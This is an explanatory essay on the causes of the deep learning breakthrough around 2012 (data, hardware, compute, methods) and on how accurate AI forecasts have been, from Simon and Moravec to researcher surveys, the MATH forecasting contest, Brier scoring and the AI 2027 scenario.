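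*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises another part of Koch and Peterson's argument, that benchmarks later narrowed the field. Support vector machines and several other approaches faded soon after about 2014, partly because more computation can reliably raise a neural network's score. Researchers who need a record score to publish in a leading journal or conference do best by "incrementally advancing proven methods". In 2012, however, the same kind of scoring had favoured an unfashionable method over proven ones.

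### Money, people and code

Most of the money arrived after the first successes, so it cannot explain AlexNet, but it helps to explain why computation kept growing so fast afterwards. Hernandez and Brown collected figures showing that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and that investment through mergers and public share offerings rose from $5 billion to $23 billion. Nvidia was worth less than $10 billion in 2012 and more than $3 trillion by late 2024, according to Understanding AI.

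Even after 2012, some advances needed little money. The smaller transformer of 2017 came from a rich company, but it trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs, which many university groups could have managed. But only a few organisations could pay for a training run the size of GPT-3's, and they would have had little reason to do so without the earlier results.

Researchers also moved toward neural networks. Leech and colleagues report that the number of papers on neural networks increased thirtyfold between 2010 and 2020, and they date the main influx of people and capital to around 2016. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, mainstream machine learning researchers had largely failed to foresee the change. In 2013, LeCun, Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations, a deep learning conference that soon became one of the leading venues in AI.

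Hiring by companies is hard to treat as a separate cause. When Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever joined Google, and when Google bought DeepMind, researchers who had already succeeded got access to far more chips. Google's resources clearly helped AlphaGo, but the same people might have kept making progress elsewhere, and there is no way to tell how much.

Shared code speeds up research by letting one group build on another's work. DeepMind, for example, reused Krizhevsky's GPU code for DQN about a year later. But code sharing became common only after the breakthrough. Open data became common earlier. Coakley and colleagues found that 68% of experimental papers at leading conferences already used open data sets in 2014.

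Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, emphasise software that adapts when a researcher changes part of a design. If someone adds a new kind of layer, automatic differentiation works out the backpropagation for it, so researchers do not have to rederive the formulas by hand and can try many more ideas. This probably sped up research after 2012, but Kaznatcheev and Kording draw an analogy with biological evolution and do not measure the effect.

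### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Its main example is neural networks, whose calculations mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this slowly because it can fetch and process only a few numbers at a time. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a mass market these were too expensive to keep improving. Video games later created a mass market for GPUs, which happened to suit the same calculations.

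In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. By Hooker's account, another group did the same task a year later with just two processor cores and four GPUs. She adds that software had also favoured symbolic AI. Its researchers could use LISP and Prolog, programming languages designed for logic, while people working on neural networks had few suitable tools until the 2000s.

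This explanation is incomplete because other methods could use GPUs too. In 2008 Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer published a way to train support vector machines on GPUs, but support vector machines still lost to AlexNet. Hooker's own sources include work from 2004 and 2006 on running neural networks on GPUs, several years before neural networks became widely accepted in the field. A network like AlexNet needed GPUs, but it also needed a large data set and a method that kept improving as it grew.

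The hardware was only partly luck. Nvidia released CUDA hoping that scientists would use its chips, though it did not have neural networks in mind. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence the design of hardware as well as adapt to it, and Google's TPUs are a clear example.

Hooker's argument may fit the present better than the past. A new chip takes two or three years and $30–80 million to develop, so companies design for methods already in commercial use. Capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional ones, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. No one can say whether capsule networks would have succeeded on other chips, and Hooker admits that such questions are hard to answer.

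### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) says that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have worked best in the end. Researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helps at first, but a method based on search or learning eventually overtakes it as computers get faster. Sutton gives chess, Go, speech and vision as examples.

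Sutton's claim fits well with the history of image recognition, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones, and with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It fits less well with TD-Gammon, which needed hand-designed features to reach the top level in the early 1990s. More training without them might have taken impractically long. This does not refute Sutton's claim, which is about the long run, but someone who needs a good program in five years may still be right to use human knowledge.

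Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had only moved their knowledge elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and this design gave the networks their advantage in the 1989 digit experiments. People also labelled every photograph that AlexNet learned from.

Sutton's side can reasonably answer that built-in knowledge has decreased over time. Repeating a filter across an image is a much more general method than using a list of edge measurements. Transformers have less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks, and Leech and colleagues report that large transformers now match the best results in vision.

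The lesson is less useful for choosing between general methods. An LSTM also learns from data and can use more computation, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it would need hundreds of times as much computation as a transformer. Someone who followed Sutton's advice in 2016 by spending everything on larger LSTMs would have wasted most of the money.

### How steady growth gives sudden results

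A method can improve steadily for years without anyone outside its own field noticing, because people look mainly at the best score. Suppose researchers can afford ten times as much computation every two years. Each tenfold increase lowers an old method's error by 5% and a new method's error by 40%, but the new method starts out much worse:

| Year | Computation | Error of old method | Error of new method | Best error |
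|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 28.5% | 48.0% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 100 | 27.1% | 28.8% | 27.1% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 25.7% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| 8 | 10,000 | 24.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The best error hardly changes for four years. It then falls by more than a third in two years and keeps falling quickly, although the only change in year 6 was which method was ahead. Someone who compared the methods in year 0 or year 2 would correctly report that the new one was worse.

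The best ImageNet scores followed a similar pattern. AlexNet was probably more sudden than this example, because the new method went from being absent from the table to first place. After it won, companies spent more on training, so the method's training budget also started to grow faster.

An idea that helps only at large scale is also harder to discover. A researcher who tests it on a small network sees a small gain, or even a loss, and has little reason to run a bigger test. Scaling laws like Kaplan's reduce this problem.

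### Jumps in other technologies

In 2020, AI Impacts published a study of sudden progress in nearly forty technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Ten jumps were clearly equivalent to more than a century of progress. They included the first nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, and the first transatlantic telegraph, which carried messages that had taken many days by ship. AI Impacts looked for trends where people already suspected a jump, so jumps this large are rarer among technological trends in general than in its sample.

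By this standard AlexNet's jump was modest. The winning ImageNet error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet's error was 9.4 points below the 2011 winner's, nearly four years of progress at that rate, so it came about three years early. If the earlier trend is instead measured using the best 2012 entry with hand-designed features, it is only one point a year, and AlexNet was about ten years ahead. AI Impacts also looked at AlexNet and did not find a jump of more than ten years. These estimates are shaky because there were only two earlier contests.

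AlphaGo was between one and nine years ahead of its trend, depending on the hardware. The same calculation is hardly possible for Atari, because the shared test was new in 2013 and had almost no record of earlier scores. None of these systems seems to have jumped as far ahead of its trend as the nuclear bomb did. Neural networks after 2012 stand out for how many moderate jumps came close together, in speech, vision, games and then language.

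### Causes that grew together

Some of the causes are impossible to separate with the available evidence. ImageNet was both a training set and a benchmark, so we can't tell from the 2012 result which role mattered more. Companies that hired the best-known researchers also bought the most chips. Data and computation also usually rise together, because a larger training run on the same small data set would soon stop helping.

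The effects of computation and method are the hardest to separate. Statistical studies of past models find that newer ones need less computation to reach the same performance, but newer models are also larger, and a method may work well partly because the model using it is large. Gundlach and colleagues mention an analysis by Whitfill, who thinks correcting for this could reduce the estimated gains from better methods about tenfold.

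*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that the influence also ran the other way, and that researchers found methods that suit large networks because they were trying to build large networks. If budgets had stayed flat, some of them might have looked for, and perhaps found, methods that help small networks.

A few experiments, such as Microsoft's speech test and Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 digit network, hold some causes fixed. But they measure the effect of one cause at one scale, and the effect may be quite different at another.

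In the numerical example above, the best error fell by 12.7 points between year 0 and year 6. It would have fallen by only 4.3 points with the old method and a thousand times more computation, and it would have risen by 50 points with the new method and the original computation. The full gain required both, so there is no correct way to divide it into percentages due to computation and to the method. The same is true of the gain from GPUs and convolutional networks in 2012.

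## How reliable the predictions were

AI progress is hard to forecast because new methods can suddenly overtake old ones, and predictions have been both far too optimistic and far too pessimistic. In the 1960s and 1970s, well-known researchers expected human-level machines within twenty years. In 2021, professional forecasters expected programs to score about 13% on a mathematics test by the following June, but the best program scored 50%.

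### Early forecasts of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, wrote in a 1965 book on automation that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His prediction had plainly failed by 1985. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so the quotation is weaker evidence of what he believed.

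Many early AI researchers were more cautious than these two forecasts and the 1958 newspaper reports about the perceptron suggest, though people often cite them to show that the field was overconfident. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a poll that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, took at a lecture series in London in 1972. Most respondents thought human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more, which meant 2022 at the earliest. Their estimate has held up much better than Simon's forecast.

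Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to excite people but too distant for many to hold the forecaster to it. They also reported that experts contradicted each other a lot, and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, agreed that a misunderstanding about what his data codes meant had led to the wrong conclusion. He noted that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had published their data.

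The data had other weaknesses. Armstrong writes in *AI timeline prediction data* that he had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years" and sometimes used the midpoint of a range. The list includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer believed. It also counts Michie's poll as one prediction, which gives dozens of cautious researchers the same weight as one person with a bold opinion.

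AI Impacts corrected and reanalysed the data in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. People who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys, and researchers working on general intelligence gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Anyone who judges expert opinion from newspapers will therefore think experts expect AI sooner than they do. Forecasters' ages had almost no correlation with their predictions (−0.017), which counts against the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it.

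The 2012 analysis holds up best on the disagreement among experts. If one expert predicts 2030 and another predicts 2100, at least one of them must be wrong by decades.

### Forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast on a calculation. In a 1998 article he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied the two:

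10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

He then extended the trend in computing prices and expected affordable machines of this power in the 2020s. He was roughly right about the hardware. By 2022, a gaming graphics card could do nearly 10¹⁴ simple operations per second.

This kind of forecast is less sensitive to errors than it looks. If the true requirement were 100 times higher, hardware would need six to seven more doublings, which would add only about ten years at one doubling every 18 months.

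Moravec's larger difficulty was predicting intelligence from hardware. He estimated the computing power a machine needs to do a brain's work, but left out the computation needed to train it. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take 95 years on a machine doing 10¹⁴ operations per second, and GPT-3 was well short of human ability in most things.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also relied partly on growth in computing power. In 2009 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI. The mean of his forecast was later, 2028, because he thought a long delay was more likely than a very early arrival. He repeated these dates at the end of 2011 and has changed them little since. They were far earlier than most researchers expected at the time, and it is too soon to say whether he was right.

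### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly asked large numbers of researchers when there will be an even chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
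|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey.

The dates in both columns have moved earlier since 2022, but the gap between them is a serious problem for anyone using them. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person could also do every job, yet in 2024 the researchers put the date for every job 56 years after the date for every task. According to Portfolio, the survey team could not fully explain the difference, though the definitions and the way of asking may have contributed. The choice of question affected the predicted date more than eight years of rapid progress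 did, which moved the date for every task by only 19 years.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) both state that the wording of the questions stayed almost the same from round to round. But AI Impacts invited authors from two machine learning conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six conferences and journals in 2024, so some of the shift may come from asking different people. Only 10% of those invited in 2024 replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less.

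A better way to track opinion is to ask the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) did this in 2019 with a small group from the 2016 survey, and their combined forecast for human-level AI moved later, from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that AlphaGo Zero or the first large language models had made these researchers expect human-level AI sooner. The big shift came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

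Nobody can check the dates for human-level AI yet. But respondents also forecast many smaller milestones, and some of those from 2016 have come due:

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | about 2025 | Agent57 did it on 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT and its successors could do it by 2023 |
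| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | People were still better in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | about 2022 | Robots were still slower |

AI learned to write sooner than the researchers predicted, but it was late on laundry and the video game Angry Birds. Both of the late tasks involve physical objects, since an Angry Birds player has to predict how a pile of blocks will fall.

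### The MATH contest

Forecasts about benchmarks can be checked sooner. In August 2021 the group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, of which the best program then solved 6.9%. When the group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond existing programs, and Clark (2021) called it "unbeatable" in a headline in *Import AI 240*.

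The contest ran on Hypermind, a site where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Their forecasts for MATH rose quickly, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected more than half the problems to be solved by 2025. The results rose much faster:

| Date | Forecast in 2021 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% by the end of 2024 |

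The last result comes from *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, a question that Barnett (2021) opened on Metaculus, another forecasting site.

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) explains that Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step. On the paper's example problem, it did this 256 times and gave the most common answer. Google announced the result on the day the forecasts came due. Steinhardt (2022) notes in *AI forecasting one year in* that if the announcement had come a day later, the record would have stayed near 7% and forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The later rows of the table show that they were too pessimistic anyway.

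Poor forecasting does not fully explain the miss. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, but Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety thought there was only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

The results on the other three benchmarks were less surprising. On MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla did well, forecasters expected 57% and the result was 68%. Programs also did somewhat better than expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat worse on photographs altered to fool them.

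Steinhardt made his own forecasts the following year and published his reasons, so readers can separate good reasoning from luck. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that both results fell near the middle of the range he had given. He had also named most of the causes of the improvement on MATH, but forgot that newer models would train on more text as well as being larger. Hypermind's forecasters did badly again on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that simply combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

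Forecasters can also overcorrect. In the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's last median forecast for June 2023 was 76.3%, about seven points too high.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score, one of the most common, is:

score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster really believes the chance is q but reports p, the score to expect is:

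q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting an honest opinion. A rule that counted any forecast above 50% as a "yes" would score 51% and 99% the same.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament. Some were experts in particular fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting all kinds of events. One question was whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to this:

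| Forecast | Probability | Score | Score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Both groups did much worse than someone who always said 50% would have. But one bad score proves little, because an event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about one time in 43. Someone who gave 2.3% for 43 unrelated events, one of which happened, would have an average score of 0.023, which is excellent.

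More seriously, the superforecasters made the same kind of mistake on all four AI questions. On average, they gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. The same language models improved on all four questions, so the four failures were not independent. Steinhardt suspects that more of the experts knew about Minerva when they made their first forecasts, which may explain part of the difference between the groups.

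The forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across the 38 questions that had come due, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so a good short-term record is not enough to decide whose long-term forecast to trust. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). One question was about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, and nobody can check the answers until the 2040s.

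### Forecasts for 2025 and "AI 2027"

By 2025, forecasts of benchmark scores had become much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI:

| Measure | Latest value in the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
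| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were furthest off on revenue, which they underestimated even though half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Part of the reason was that the starting figure of $4.7 billion included an outdated number for OpenAI. Up-to-date numbers would have raised it to about $6.4 billion, but tripling that gives $19 billion, which is still far too low.

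"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author, made bolder claims. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become far more capable than people. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *50* (2026) that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The timing was therefore closer to Kokotajlo's best guess than to the whole group's view.

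People took the scenario seriously partly because of an earlier one, a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo described the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right. He expected American limits on chip exports to China about a year and a half later than they came, and he predicted a wave of AI-written propaganda that did not happen. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports an international panel's view that few people predicted where AI would be in 2026. Kokotajlo made many separate claims, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Still, people remember his post because it came true, and nobody has counted the similar posts that did not, so grading his next scenario is a fairer test.

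*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario. It compares how fast each measure moved with the pace in the scenario, and estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the project had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast.

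The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The mean over individual predictions is 0.75 and the median is 0.84, but 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew as expected. The authors preferred to average over categories, which gives a lower figure, so they do not seem to have chosen the method to make the results look good.

Their verdict that most of the scenario's descriptions were on pace is less firm, because they were judging their own wording and some of it was vague. One reader objected that they had never defined what they meant by models being updated "frequently". They also admitted one clear error. The AI Futures Project told a reader that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later found that experienced programmers had worked more slowly with AI tools.

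After this slow start, the forecasters pushed their dates for automation later as 2025 went on. Kokotajlo then moved his median for fully automated programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in their original method. It extrapolated from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, although nobody knew what length would correspond to full automation.

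In November 2026 they changed their minds more sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance even under their most aggressive model. All of them now expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed its development.

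METR's estimate was very uncertain, however, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times. If the same share of that speed-up were due to AI, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times, and most of the surprise would disappear. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also argues from OpenAI's internal data that AI's ability to finish real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the opposite criticism, that the forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when the companies were already reporting the change.

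Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will be the first that can be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of it coming true at about 6% and gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

### Radiologists, driverless cars and sceptics

Some of the best-known failed predictions were about jobs rather than test scores. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, and hospitals were still short of radiologists in the mid-2020s. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and a program that does well on one hospital's images may do worse on another's. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant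 only the analysis of images.

The same site has settled five forecasts and marked four of them wrong. But it collects the "loudest" predictions, so this is weak evidence about forecasters who attract less attention.

Makers of driverless cars were also too optimistic. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be able to use them within about five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million self-driving taxis by the end of 2020, but they did not appear. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. Musk also predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* judges "mostly false".

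A good test score can be misleading for a task like driving. A driving program that made one important decision a second and got 99.9% of them right would still make 3.6 mistakes an hour. An error rate of 0.1% hardly matters in an image-recognition contest, but eliminating it from a self-driving car takes years of work.

Sceptics have made confident mistakes too. In 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and could only play chess. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that even a far larger successor to GPT-3 would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions about situations like this.

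In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the early successes of symbolic AI would not lead to general intelligence. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines his criticism as one of five predictions. Dreyfus was closer to the truth than Simon was that same year, and his scepticism held up for a long time. He was too dismissive of chess programs and lost to one in 1967, but that mistake did not refute his broader argument.

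### Whether anyone foresaw the turn of 2012–2013

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of experts on the future of AI, conducted in 2012 and 2013, around the time AlexNet won the ImageNet contest and DeepMind was building its Atari player. The median respondent gave an even chance of human-level AI between about 2040 and 2050. Asked which kinds of research would contribute most, about 40% chose neural networks, and slightly more chose cognitive science.

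The group was also unusual. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 people came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Mainstream researchers were probably even less likely to expect neural networks to become the dominant approach.

A few people predicted the direction correctly, and for good reasons. LeCun and his colleagues argued in 1998 that recognition systems would improve by relying more on learning and less on hand-made rules, because data and computing power were becoming cheaper, but they gave no date. By early 2012 the evidence was stronger, since deep networks had already beaten other methods at two very different tasks, speech recognition at Microsoft and the traffic-sign contest. But nobody seems to have published a forecast of the score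 that a neural network would reach on ImageNet, or of how soon a program would learn Atari games from the screen.

Hinton and LeCun can easily get too much credit for foresight. They had believed in neural networks since the 1980s, and for many of the years that followed, a prediction of rapid success would have been wrong. Hinton also made the radiologist forecast, four years after AlexNet, for much the same reasons that he had expected networks to succeed at vision.

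Legg came closest to making a proper forecast. At the end of 2011, ten months before AlexNet's win, he wrote that he expected an impressive early form of general AI within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. He was then helping to run DeepMind, which was trying to build such a system. By the end of 2019, separate networks could do each of these things, but no single well-known system combined them. DeepMind's Gato followed in 2022. It could caption images, chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm with one set of weights, though it did not process sound. Legg was therefore right about the method but a few years early on the date.
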